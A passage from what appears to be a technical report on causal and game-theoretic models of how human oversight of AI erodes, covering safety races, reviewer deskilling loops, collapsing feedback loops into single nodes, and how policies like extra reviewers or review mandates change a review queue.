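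Like a cyclic SCM, a causal game can have several solutions or none. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer questions with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. If a firm that reduces oversight alone gets a payoff of 2, the probability that a given firm is thorough is 0, 0.5 or 1. To get a single figure, a modeller has to specify how likely each equilibrium is, because the payoffs don't determine those probabilities.

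The second layer is most useful for interventions, because it distinguishes those that people can adapt to from those they can't. Suppose both firms have reduced oversight and a regulator forces one of them to be thorough. If the other firm doesn't find out, it carries on as before. If it knows before choosing its rule, it becomes thorough too when reduced oversight would earn it 2, and both firms earn 3. When reduced oversight would earn it 4, it keeps its oversight reduced and the regulated firm earns 0. Most regulation is public, but an intervention on the event graph alone covers only the case where the other firm doesn't find out.

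Hammond and colleagues use a simplified model of British home insurance to show how much adaptation can matter. Two insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244, because switching is a nuisance and some customers never do. A regulator proposed banning the price difference and expected customers to benefit. In the model, the insurers adapt to the ban by each setting a single price, one at £288 and the other at £250, and the average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. The insurers do better by keeping prices high for customers who won't leave than by competing for those who will. If the regulator also makes switching free, the price falls to £224 and the gain rises to £72.

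These calculations assume that all players know the game's probabilities and payoffs. Hammond and colleagues can represent players who settle for a nearly best choice, but they leave players with different beliefs about the game to other work.

### Do people play the equilibrium?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a race game, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary company against one rival. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split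 the prize.

Winners, but not losers, could also suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

If players could only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, the 60% group would face the same kind of choice as the two firms when a firm that reduces oversight alone gets 2. Two Safe players expect 59 points each, and two Unsafe players about 27 each. If one plays Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player expects about 5 and the Unsafe player about 49. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that both players choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe are equilibria for any maximum risk between about 52% and 92%.

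The prediction changes if players can react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival, one that starts Safe and one that starts Unsafe. Choosing Safe whatever the rival does is then no longer an equilibrium strategy, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, copy Safe from then on, and win by half a step with little risk. In equilibrium, players choose Unsafe in every round when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, and Safe in every round when it is 90%.

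| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

*The experimental figures leave out the first round.*

People did not behave as the equilibrium predicts. It predicts a complete reversal between 60% and 90%, but Fernández Domingos and Han found practically no difference in that comparison, which they had registered in advance. Even the higher figure for the 10% group is uncertain. They added this group later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the 10% group's figure was not statistically significantly higher.

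Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which people tend to copy strategies that earn more, and report that it reproduces the pattern. But in the version that fits best, people respond very weakly to earnings. Someone who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it with a probability of only 62%, compared with 50% if they ignored earnings. The fit is therefore weak evidence that players find their best response.

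The experiment better supports the loop itself. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis.

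Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these findings come from exploratory analyses and don't isolate the causal effect of one move on the next. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The race was also short, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Each person played one race and had little chance to learn from experience. AI developers have more time and better advice, but they also have no earlier race of this kind to learn from.

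In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), AI language models played the same race with two to five players. Some models could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and equivalent descriptions of the game could lead to different choices. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, contrary to a simple reading of the race model.

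### Adding a state that changes

A game with fixed payoffs also needs a fixed list of players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may have more. In the race model, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 0% to 60%, so a wrong assumption about who is racing can change the conclusion. The payoffs matter just as much, and nobody has measured whether real developers are closer to the firms that earn 4 by cutting back alone or to those that earn 2. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and focuses on estimating its size.

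For oversight erosion, the most serious omission is reviewers' gradual loss of skill. Suppose two firms have both reduced oversight. Each would earn 3 if both were thorough, and a firm that reduced oversight alone would earn 2. Suppose also that each year of reduced oversight erodes their reviewers' skill and lowers the payoff from both being thorough by 0.5. At first, the firms could return to thorough oversight and stay there if each trusted the other to do the same. After three years, being thorough together would pay only 1.5, so each firm would gain by cutting back, at least if it considered only that year's earnings. The better equilibrium would no longer exist, but an analysis using the original payoffs would still show two equilibria.

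Stochastic games can represent this because they continue over many periods and have a state, such as reviewers' skill, that the players' choices change and that affects later payoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a similar game in continuous time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

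The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Restraint here means "pacing", which the heads of several American AI companies endorsed in September 2026. The leading firm waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. But if the firms are already too far above the threshold, they keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose too much by waiting. The outcome therefore depends on where they start, as it does for the learner who delegates to AI.

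Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible. When teams set their safety only once, knowing that a rival is close tempts them to take risks, but firms that keep adjusting can use the same knowledge to punish a rival that breaks away. Companies can change their oversight at any time, so Fudenberg and Koh's argument for openness seems more relevant to oversight erosion.

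However, the safety threshold in this game rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If people get worse at checking AI as firms delegate more to it, the threshold should rise more slowly or fall. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also treats the speed of safety learning as an outside input. Therefore, neither model contains the deskilling loop, although both have a place where a modeller could add it.

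*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes one way to build such a game, by turning an SCM into a game with states in which each move is an intervention on a variable that a player controls. A modeller could start from the equations for delegation, skill and pressure and let several firms each choose how much to delegate. This would put both loops in one model, but the modeller would also have to specify each firm's payoffs at every level of skill.

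## Can a whole loop be treated as a single node?

Unrolled graphs, cyclic models and games all represent delegation (D), reviewer skill (S) and competitive pressure (C) as separate variables, and all require numbers that nobody has measured. Drawing the whole loop as one node takes much less work and makes the graph acyclic again, but it hides what happens inside the loop. A single node is also accurate only if the loop settles much faster than its surroundings change.

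### Merging the variables

The modeller groups together variables that can all reach one another along the arrows. These groups are the strongly connected components that sigma-separation also uses. Each component becomes one node, with an arrow from one node to another wherever a variable in the first directly affects a variable in the second.

The resulting graph never contains a loop. If arrows led from one node to another and back, the variables in both nodes could all reach one another, so they would belong to the same component and the modeller would already have merged them.

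*Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) proves that no other grouping gives a more detailed acyclic graph, because splitting a component always leaves a loop between its parts. Careless grouping can also add loops. In the paper's example, X₁ affects a loop of three variables, and the loop affects X₅. Only four of the 52 ways to group these five variables give an acyclic graph. Merging X₁ with X₅ creates a new loop, because the merged node both affects the original loop and is affected by it. A modeller who put "cheaper AI tools" and "AI accidents" into one node called "AI industry" could make the same mistake.

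In the running example, merging the loop leaves one node, "state of oversight", with the push as its input. Suppose the harm is missed errors, and that these equal D − S, so they rise as delegation increases or skill declines. The graph is then push → state of oversight → missed errors.

### Replacing the loop with a function

Merging only redraws the graph. The node still stands for three numbers, and nothing in the drawing gives their response to the push. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, point out that a modeller can always merge a loop, whatever its equations are. Marginalising is a stronger step, which removes the loop's variables from the model and puts a function from inputs to outputs in their place. In the example, delegation settles at 2 × push and skill at −1 × push, so the function is

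missed errors = 3 × push

Bongers and colleagues prove that collapsing a loop is safe if its equations have exactly one solution for every input. The smaller model treats the loop as a "black box" and still correctly predicts both the effects of every intervention on the variables outside it and what would have happened in a particular case if those variables had been set differently.

Without unique solvability, such a function may not exist. In one of their counterexamples, the variable x₂ inside the box must satisfy x₂² = x₁². If somebody sets x₁ to 3, x₂ could be 3 or −3, and no function of x₁ can return both. The learner in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, who can end with full skill or none, presents the same problem.

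Marginalising only part of a loop doesn't remove the loop. If a modeller eliminates skill and pressure but keeps delegation, the remaining equation is D = 0.5 D + push, in which delegation still depends on itself.

The choice of outputs matters too. Desai and colleagues show that when a system keeps adjusting until it meets a target, the value the target variable settles at carries no information about the rest of the system. In the earlier example of an organisation with an error target, a regulator who wants to learn about skill should therefore monitor delegation rather than the error rate.

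### Fluctuations that the function leaves out

The function gives only the settled response, but small events, such as a reviewer resigning or a rival launching a product, disturb real organisations all the time. The loop passes each disturbance on to all its variables, so they vary together.

Suppose weak skill causes missed errors and competitive pressure causes rushed releases. A burst of delegation lowers skill and raises pressure in the next quarter, so missed errors and rushed releases both increase, although neither causes the other. If independent disturbances of equal variance affect delegation, skill and pressure every quarter, skill and pressure correlate at about −0.3, even when the push stays constant.

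After marginalising, the graph contains only the push and the two outcomes, and its arrows don't account for this correlation. The modeller has to connect missed errors and rushed releases with a bidirected edge, a two-headed arrow (↔) that marks a hidden common cause. The graph still has no loops, but it is no longer a plain DAG.

Desai and colleagues work out how strong these edges can get, using a loop of two variables. As an illustration, let x be delegation and y the strictness of audits:

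Rate of change of x = −d x − 2y + push + noise

Rate of change of y = x − d y + noise

More delegation prompts stricter audits, and stricter audits cut delegation, so this is a balancing loop. The damping, d, is the rate at which each variable returns to normal by itself. For a lasting push of 1, audit strictness settles on average at 1/(d² + 2). If the noise in both equations has unit strength, the general formula of Desai and colleagues gives the variance of delegation as

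(6 + 2d²) / (4d(d² + 2))

| Damping | Average audit strictness | Variance of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 750 |

Below a damping of 0.1, average strictness hardly changes, while the variance of delegation grows about tenfold from row to row. With no damping, the equations still have exactly one solution, but delegation and audits swing around it and never settle. Somebody who checked only long-run averages would see nothing wrong. Rising variance could be an early warning, since it appears before the loop loses stability.

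The shared noise can also bias effects estimated from records. With a damping of 1, holding delegation one unit higher makes audits one unit stricter. Yet a regression of audit strictness on delegation gives −0.125, as if delegation made audits laxer. Desai and colleagues get an estimate of 0.99 by using a slow outside influence on delegation as an instrument.

A fast loop can still have large fluctuations. Desai and colleagues compare two pairs of variables, all of which return to normal at the same rate. In the first pair, neither variable affects the other, and each has a variance of 0.5. In the second, one variable drives the other with a coefficient of 10, which raises the driven variable's variance to 25.5. A team that relies heavily on another team's approvals could amplify disturbances in the same way, even if both teams recover quickly from their own.

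### Can data reveal the collapsed graph?

Madaleno and colleagues prove that all versions of a linear, non-Gaussian model that fit the same data have the same collapsed graph. The loop in their five-variable example could run in either direction without changing the data, but both versions collapse to X₁ → loop → X₅.

The versions differ only in which variable each equation determines, and the core of the proof is that equations can be reassigned only within a loop. An equation can determine only a variable that appears in it, so if it is reassigned, its new variable must be a direct cause of its old one. The equation that determined that cause must then be reassigned to one of the cause's own direct causes, and so on, until an equation is reassigned to the variable that lost its equation first. These reassignments trace a path of arrows back to its start, which is a loop. Each component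 therefore keeps the same set of equations, and so the same arrows from outside.

This result doesn't require stability, unlike the methods that assume it to choose between versions, but data on runaway erosion still wouldn't fit the static equations. In simulations with ten variables, the algorithm recovered the collapsed graph as the sample size grew, even when some arrows inside the loops stayed wrong. With 20 to 100 variables, it needed up to 100,000 samples to find the groups reliably, far more than any study of oversight has.

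The algorithm drops every effect below a chosen threshold, so it can remove a weak arrow and split a loop. If it dropped the arrow from skill to delegation, the graph would show skill only as an effect of delegation, and the deskilling loop would disappear. Madaleno and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes. They tested the method only on synthetic data, because they know of no public dataset with loops and an agreed correct graph.

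### One node in a threat model

A threat model traces how a cause could lead to harm, and the graph push → state of oversight → missed errors may be enough for that. Standard DAG methods work on this graph again, and an analyst can use it to estimate how much harm a cheaper AI tool would add. But a regulator can't use it to decide which arrow inside the "state of oversight" node to cut.

In a second invented organisation, lost skill has a weaker effect on delegation than in the running example (0.2 instead of 0.6), and competitive pressure has a stronger one (1 instead of 0.5). The total loop gain is 0.5 in both.

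| After a lasting push of 1 | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 3 | 3 |
| Delegation | 2 | 2 |
| Delegation if training keeps skill at its starting level | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Delegation if an agreement keeps pressure at its starting level | 1.43 | 1.11 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

The two organisations have identical collapsed models, but training lowers delegation more in the first and an agreement between rivals lowers it more in the second. Madaleno and colleagues therefore exclude interventions on a single variable inside a loop, since the effect depends on arrows they can't identify from their data. They allow interventions that set every variable in the node at once, but no regulator is likely to control delegation, skill and competitive pressure together.

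### Does deskilling settle fast enough?

So far the push has been constant. If it changes continually, the loop keeps adjusting, and the function describes a state the organisation hasn't reached. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020) restates Simon and Ando's 1961 theorem that weakly linked groups of variables behave almost independently for a limited time. According to *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, grouping works because each group reaches a temporary balance long before the whole system does.

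Desai and colleagues give examples of how much faster a group has to be than its surroundings. For a line of automated vehicles with a supervisor five times slower than the vehicles' own controls, treating the vehicles as settled predicted the supervisor's speed of response to within 1%. Predicting the size of the supervisor's fluctuations to within 10% required it to be about 76 times slower. These ratios don't carry over directly to organisations, but a loop that is only slightly faster than its surroundings isn't fast enough.

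A quick reaction also isn't enough to justify treating a loop as a single node. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns computer systems, classifies a mechanism by how long its state lasts. Software that adds servers may react to demand at once but keep the servers running for a long time, so an analyst can't average out its effects. Similarly, a manager may delegate more within days of noticing weak reviewers, but the reviewers' lost skill can persist for years.

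Evidence on how fast skill fades is scattered:

- The possible loss among the Polish doctors appeared within three months. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss in Norway, where the experienced doctors' final unaided examinations came about four months, on average, after those with AI.
- *Surgery and technical skill decay* finds no single time frame for surgical skills. The shortest it reports is 11 weeks.
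- In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors.
- Medical students who learned resuscitation scored 90% after one month, 74% after 18, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42, in a study that *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* cites.

The resuscitation scores took about two and a half years to level off. Most of these figures come from trainees who had stopped practising a manual skill, whereas people who review an AI's work usually still get some practice and rely more on judgement. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few studies designed to measure skill decay and little data on senior doctors.

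AI changes within months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 two and a half months apart, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. With a ratio of five, a loop whose surroundings double every seven months would have to settle within a month or two, which is faster than the fastest surgical decay on record.

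The running example shows how large the error could be. Suppose the push doubles every seven months, and delegation and pressure adjust immediately but skill takes time. Skill's adjustment time is how long it would take to cover 63% of the distance to its new level if delegation stayed fixed.

| Adjustment time of skill | Delegation per unit of current push | Skill per unit of current push |
|---|---|---|
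| None (collapsed node) | 2 | −1 |
| 3 months | 1.76 | −0.68 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | −0.34 |
| 3 years | 1.36 | −0.15 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

With an adjustment time of three years, the collapsed node overstates today's loss of skill almost sevenfold. Fitting a single node to today's data makes the opposite mistake, which seems more dangerous. The modeller would conclude that each unit of push lowers skill by 0.15, when the eventual loss is 1. Most of the deskilling would still be to come even if AI stopped improving.

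Better AI may also slow the loop down. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who practise when the AI fails, which lets them close some of the gap between their skill and the AI's. The largest share of the gap they can close in one period is the learning rate times π(1 − π), where π is the AI's reliability. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% cuts this share from 0.09 to 0.0099 times the learning rate, so relearning becomes about nine times slower.

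A single node for the whole loop is therefore hard to defend while AI changes this fast, but a modeller can still collapse the fast part. If rivals respond within weeks, solving only the competition loop gives

D = 1.25 × push − 0.75 × S

This leaves only delegation and skill in a loop, which the modeller can unroll year by year. The modeller might also collapse reviewers' attention into a single node if it recovers after a night's rest, since a day is short even compared with the months between AI models.

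## Does it matter how oversight is restored?

In an acyclic model, do(X = x) has one meaning, because X has its own equation and the intervention replaces it. But a system at equilibrium can satisfy equations that don't belong to any one variable, so two measures that bring a variable to the same value can have different effects on everything else. If a regulator demands a shorter review backlog, for example, the result may be more careful reviews, fewer submissions or automatic approvals, depending on how the organisation complies.

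### A bathtub and a review queue

The standard example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, which Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon analysed in 1994. The water rises until the pressure at the drain pushes it out as fast as it comes in. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, describes the settled tub with three equations:

- Outflow = inflow
- Outflow = drain area × √pressure
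- Pressure = gravity × depth

The same equations can describe a queue of AI work that waits for human review:

| Bathtub | Review queue | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | Work submitted | 100 items a day |
| Outflow | Work reviewed | 100 items a day |
| Drain area | Reviewer capacity | 10 |
| Pressure | Time pressure, the urge to review fast | 100 |
| Depth | Backlog | 100 items |
| Gravity | Time pressure per waiting item | 1 |

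*Illustration with invented numbers. Time pressure is unrelated to competitive pressure (C).*

For the queue, we can call the three equations the balance equation, the review equation and the pressure equation.

Suppose the capacity of 10 means ten reviewers, who each work eight hours a day and spend 48 minutes on each item. If the organisation hires ten more, the team at first reviews 200 items a day and the backlog shrinks. As it shrinks, time pressure falls and the reviewers slow down, until they again review the 100 items that arrive each day. Time pressure has dropped from 100 to 25, and each item gets 96 minutes. A regulator who measured oversight by the number of items reviewed would wrongly conclude that the hiring had not improved it.

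Deskilling is just as hard to see in that number. If lost skill cuts the team's capacity from 10 to 8, the team still reviews 100 items a day, but time pressure rises to about 156.

Telling reviewers to worry less about the backlog doesn't help in the long run. If each waiting item causes half as much time pressure as before, reviewers slow down, the backlog grows to 200 items, and time pressure returns to 100. This is like moving the bathtub to Mars, where gravity is weaker. Mooij shows that this changes only the water's depth.

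### Simon's causal ordering

Simon published a method in 1953 for working out which variable determines which in a set of equations. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, restate it as a procedure:

1. Decide which variables get their values from outside the system. In the queue, these are the work submitted, reviewer capacity and the time pressure per waiting item.
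2. Find the smallest group of equations that contains exactly as many unknown variables as equations.
3. Solve that group, and draw an arrow to its variables from every known variable that appears in it.
4. Treat the solved variables as known, and repeat until no equations remain.

The balance equation has only one unknown, so it determines the work reviewed. The review equation then gives time pressure, and the pressure equation gives the backlog. The resulting graph is work submitted → work reviewed → time pressure → backlog, with another arrow from capacity to time pressure.

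This ordering has no loop, although the queue works by feedback. It also reverses the causal direction a manager would see from day to day. A longer backlog raises time pressure while the queue is adjusting, but once the queue settles, the time pressure needed to keep up with submissions determines the length of the backlog.

Causal ordering doesn't remove every loop. In the running example, the equations for delegation, skill and competitive pressure have to be solved together, so the procedure puts the three variables in one group, the same group that became a single node in the last section.

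The result also depends on the choice in step 1. Blom and colleagues give the example of a room's temperature and its thermometer reading. The equation "temperature = reading" doesn't show which causes which, and the modeller settles this by treating temperature as an outside variable. Kalinin makes the same point about equilibrium laws in general, whose ordering depends on which variables the modeller holds fixed from outside.

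### Three ways to shorten the backlog

A bipartite graph has one kind of node for variables and another for equations, with a line from each variable to every equation it appears in. Mooij's bipartite graphical causal models use these graphs, so an intervention can specify both the variable it sets and the equation it replaces. Mooij writes this as do(f: X = x), where f is the equation, using notation that Blom and colleagues had already proposed. Mooij adds a physical procedure for each bathtub intervention that leaves the equations with exactly one solution.

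Suppose a regulator wants the backlog cut from 100 items to 25. Each of the three equations could make way for "backlog = 25":

| What the organisation does | What happens in the bathtub | Equation replaced | Items recorded as reviewed per day | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns work away when 25 items are waiting | Somebody cuts the tub down, and it overflows | Balance | 50 | 25 |
| Approves new work automatically | Somebody blocks the drain and pipes the inflow straight to the outflow | Review | 100 | 25 |
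| Allows only 25 items in the queue, so submitters press reviewers directly | Somebody seals the tub when it is full | Pressure | 100 | 100 |

*Illustration with invented numbers. Reviewer capacity is 10 in every row.*

Turning work away gives reviewers more time per item, but half of the submitted work never reaches them. Oversight improves if the AI system's users drop that half, but if they use it anyway, 50 items a day go unreviewed.

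Automatic approval produces the same backlog, time pressure and recorded output as hiring ten more reviewers, although nobody is reviewing the new work. An auditor would need to know the team's capacity as well as these three figures to tell the two apart, because ten reviewers under a time pressure of 25 can review only 50 items a day.

A graph of the variables alone can't show these differences. In the ordering from the last part, the backlog comes last, so a reader would expect changing it to affect nothing else. This is true only when the organisation replaces the pressure equation. Iwasaki and Simon called such a graph "the causal graph", which Blom and colleagues consider a misnomer. The graph still correctly shows which variables are independent in settled systems. For example, if capacity is unrelated to submissions, then capacity and the amount reviewed are unrelated across many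 settled teams.

Mooij also uses the bipartite graph to work out which findings from one situation apply to another. The relationship between pressure and outflow is the same in overflowing tubs of different heights, so a trial in which teams turn work away at 25 items can help predict what would happen at 50. Findings from ordinary tubs aren't guaranteed to apply to overflowing ones, because the overflow changes which variable determines which. A small trial of the measure may therefore be more useful than years of earlier records.

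### Limiting submissions or mandating a review rate

Suppose the organisation wants reviewers to handle only 50 items a day, so that each item gets 96 minutes. It could limit submissions to 50 a day. This replaces the balance equation with "work reviewed = 50" and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The queue settles with a time pressure of 25 and a backlog of 25 items.

It could instead order reviewers to spend 96 minutes on every item. This replaces the review equation with "work reviewed = 50", but the balance equation still requires 100, so no equilibrium remains. The backlog grows by 50 items each working day and reaches 1,100 after 20 days.

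If the mandated rate is exactly 100 items a day, the equations no longer contradict each other, but a backlog of any size satisfies them, so the queue stays at whatever length it had when the rule began.

Mooij finds that replacing any of the bathtub's three equations can fix the depth. Replacing either the balance or the review equation can fix the pressure, but only replacing the balance equation can fix the outflow.

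Minimum review times are still a reasonable policy, but the organisation needs to combine them with other changes. If it also limits submissions to fewer than 50 a day, or more than doubles the number of reviewers, the queue can stabilise. Otherwise, the queue will keep growing until people change their behaviour. Reviewers may record time that they didn't spend, managers may release work unreviewed, or submitters may give up. These responses change different equations, and the model can't predict which will occur.

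The expression do(work reviewed = 50) could mean either the limit or the mandate, so two competent modellers could give opposite answers to the same question. Causal ordering pairs the amount reviewed with the balance equation, so a modeller who follows it would read the expression as a limit on submissions. The usual way to turn the process into an SCM pairs the amount reviewed with the review equation, so the same expression becomes a mandated rate with no equilibrium.

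### Which models can represent the difference?

Mooij arranges the main kinds of causal model in a hierarchy, in which each kind includes all those before it:

| Kind of model | What it allows | Example from this report |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Bayesian network | A loop-free graph with a probability table for each variable | C → D → S |
| Acyclic SCM | Equations, which can also give what would have happened in a particular case | The gas grill |
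| Simple SCM | Loops, if every subset of the equations has exactly one solution | Delegation, skill and competitive pressure |
| General SCM | Loops with no solution or several | The learner who ends with full skill or none |
| Bipartite graphical causal model | Equations that don't belong to one variable each | The review queue |
| Causal constraints model | Equations that hold only under listed interventions | The review desk with a fixed headcount |

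The first four give each variable a single equation or table to replace, so the review queue doesn't fit any of them. The running example doesn't need a bipartite model if each of its equations describes how one variable responds to the others. But if delegation is adjusted to meet a target, as in the earlier organisation with an error target, the modeller should check whether the same ambiguity arises.

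Causal constraints models can also represent laws that no intervention can break. Blom and colleagues, who introduced these models, give the ideal gas law as an example, which links a gas's pressure, temperature and volume. In an SCM, interventions could set all three to values that violate the law. Similarly, the share of work delegated to AI and the share not delegated always add up to 1. An SCM with an equation for each share would let a modeller set both to 0.8, while a causal constraints model would correctly have no solution for that intervention.

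A more general model can have drawbacks. Causal constraints models, for example, originally had no graph. Bipartite models have a graph with its own separation rule for finding independences. However, Mooij's proof of that rule requires each group of equations in the causal ordering to have exactly one solution, so it doesn't cover the learner with two possible outcomes.

### Policies that adjust a variable without fixing it

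Few policies hold a variable at an exact value. A tax on AI tools or an extra approval step makes delegation less attractive, but organisations still respond to their reviewers' skill and to their rivals. Besserve and Schölkopf (2021), in *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems*, argue that such soft interventions, which leave the graph's arrows in place, are closer to what people can do in real systems.

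Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, study a simple kind of soft intervention. It replaces X = f(causes) with

X = a × f(causes) + b

The scale factor a strengthens or weakens the response to all causes, and the shift b adds a constant. Setting a to 0 and b to x gives do(X = x), so fixing a variable is a special case of this intervention. In one of the paper's examples, consumption and income raise each other. A reform that multiplies the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1 raises average income from 1.13 to 2.05 and average consumption from 1.56 to 2.02.

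The choice matters in the running example as well. Three measures could each reduce delegation from 2 to 1 under a lasting push of 1, but they would differ if a better AI tool later doubled the push:

| Measure | Delegation with a push of 1 | Delegation with a push of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| A legal cap at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An approval step that weakens every reason to delegate by a third (a = 2/3) | 1 | 2 |
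| A subsidy for human work that lowers delegation by a constant amount (b = −0.5) | 1 | 3 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

The cap breaks both loops. The approval step reduces the loop gain from 0.5 to 0.33. The subsidy leaves it at 0.5, so feedback amplifies the effect of the better tool as strongly as before. In a trial with today's tools, the three measures would appear equally effective.

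A policy can also change how fast a variable moves. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) distinguishes this from holding the variable fixed, because the variable can still settle at a new level. For example, a second team might take 20 items a day from the review queue. The original team then reviews 80 a day, and its backlog and time pressure both settle at 64.

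### When does an adjusted loop still have a solution?

According to Saha and colleagues, shifting and scaling are safe if the model is a contraction. This means that inserting any two different states of the system into the right-hand sides of the equations gives results that are closer together than the original states, by at least a fixed proportion. The largest ratio of the new distance to the old, κ, must therefore be below 1.

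Saha and colleagues prove that every contraction is a simple SCM, and that it remains simple after any shifts, as long as every scale factor is from −1 to 1. The same is true after several such interventions in a row. Repeatedly applying a contraction's equations leads to its solution from any starting point, so the guarantee covers both having a solution and reaching it step by step.

The running example satisfies the condition, with a κ of about 0.78. The three measures in the table are therefore safe in this sense.

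For scale factors above 1, the guarantee still holds if the largest factor times κ is below 1, which allows factors up to about 1.28 here. This test is cautious, because delegation still settles for factors between 1.28 and 2 if only the delegation equation is scaled. At a factor of 2, for example when a bonus scheme doubles the response to every reason for delegating, the loop gain is 1 and the equations have no solution.

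Measures meant to protect oversight can have scale factors above 1 too, as when an organisation makes its audit rule respond more strongly.

The condition's main weakness is that it must hold in every state the system could be in. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic feedback systems with only one equilibrium violate it in some states. A system with two equilibria, such as the learner's, can never satisfy it. Besserve and Schölkopf offer a more local guarantee for small soft interventions near a known equilibrium. If the equations pass a test at that equilibrium, exactly one solution remains nearby after the intervention. But the test doesn't establish that the system will move to that solution, and a large reform may be outside the guarantee's range.

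### When submitters respond to better review

In the example so far, the queue receives 100 items a day whatever the reviewers do. If faster or less hurried review encourages people to submit more AI work, part of the benefit disappears. Besserve and Schölkopf describe the same problem in energy policy, called the rebound effect. More efficient production lowers prices, lower prices raise demand, and the extra demand uses up some of the energy saved. In their toy model of a three-sector economy, the rebound was so strong that total energy demand rose.

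Suppose submissions to the review queue equal 10,000 divided by time pressure, which again gives 100 items a day at the start. Suppose also that reviewers initially miss 10 errors a day, and that the chance of missing an error in an item is proportional to how many items each reviewer handles.

| Measure | Items submitted per day | Time pressure | Missed errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 10 |
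| Ten more reviewers, submissions stay the same | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| Ten more reviewers, submissions respond | 159 | 63 | 12.6 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

With this response, the reviewers are less rushed but miss more errors in total, because they review much more work. The organisation could prevent this by hiring the reviewers and limiting submissions to 100 a day. Besserve and Schölkopf likewise add a second intervention, a tax that adapts to keep the price from falling, and total energy demand then declines. In their simplest example, multiplying one equation in a loop by u and the next by 1/u leaves the second variable unchanged.

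Nobody has measured how strongly submissions of AI work respond to the speed or quality of review. But some effect is plausible, because review adds to the time and effort of using AI. A modeller who treats submissions as an outside variable assumes there is no effect.

### What must a modeller specify?

Before claiming that a measure restores oversight, a modeller needs to state:

- which variable counts as oversight, since the number of items reviewed can stay the same while the time spent on each one doubles;
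- which equation the measure replaces or adjusts, and which equations stay in force;
- whether the measure fixes a variable, shifts it or rescales its response, and by how much;
- which people can respond to the measure, and which variables the model holds constant;
- whether the changed system has an equilibrium and reaches it from its current state;
- how long the measure lasts, because a temporary measure can have a permanent effect in some systems and none in others.

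A complete claim about the ten extra reviewers would be that they double the time spent on each item, from 48 to 96 minutes, provided that submissions stay at 100 a day, the new reviewers are as skilled as the old ones, and the organisation keeps them.
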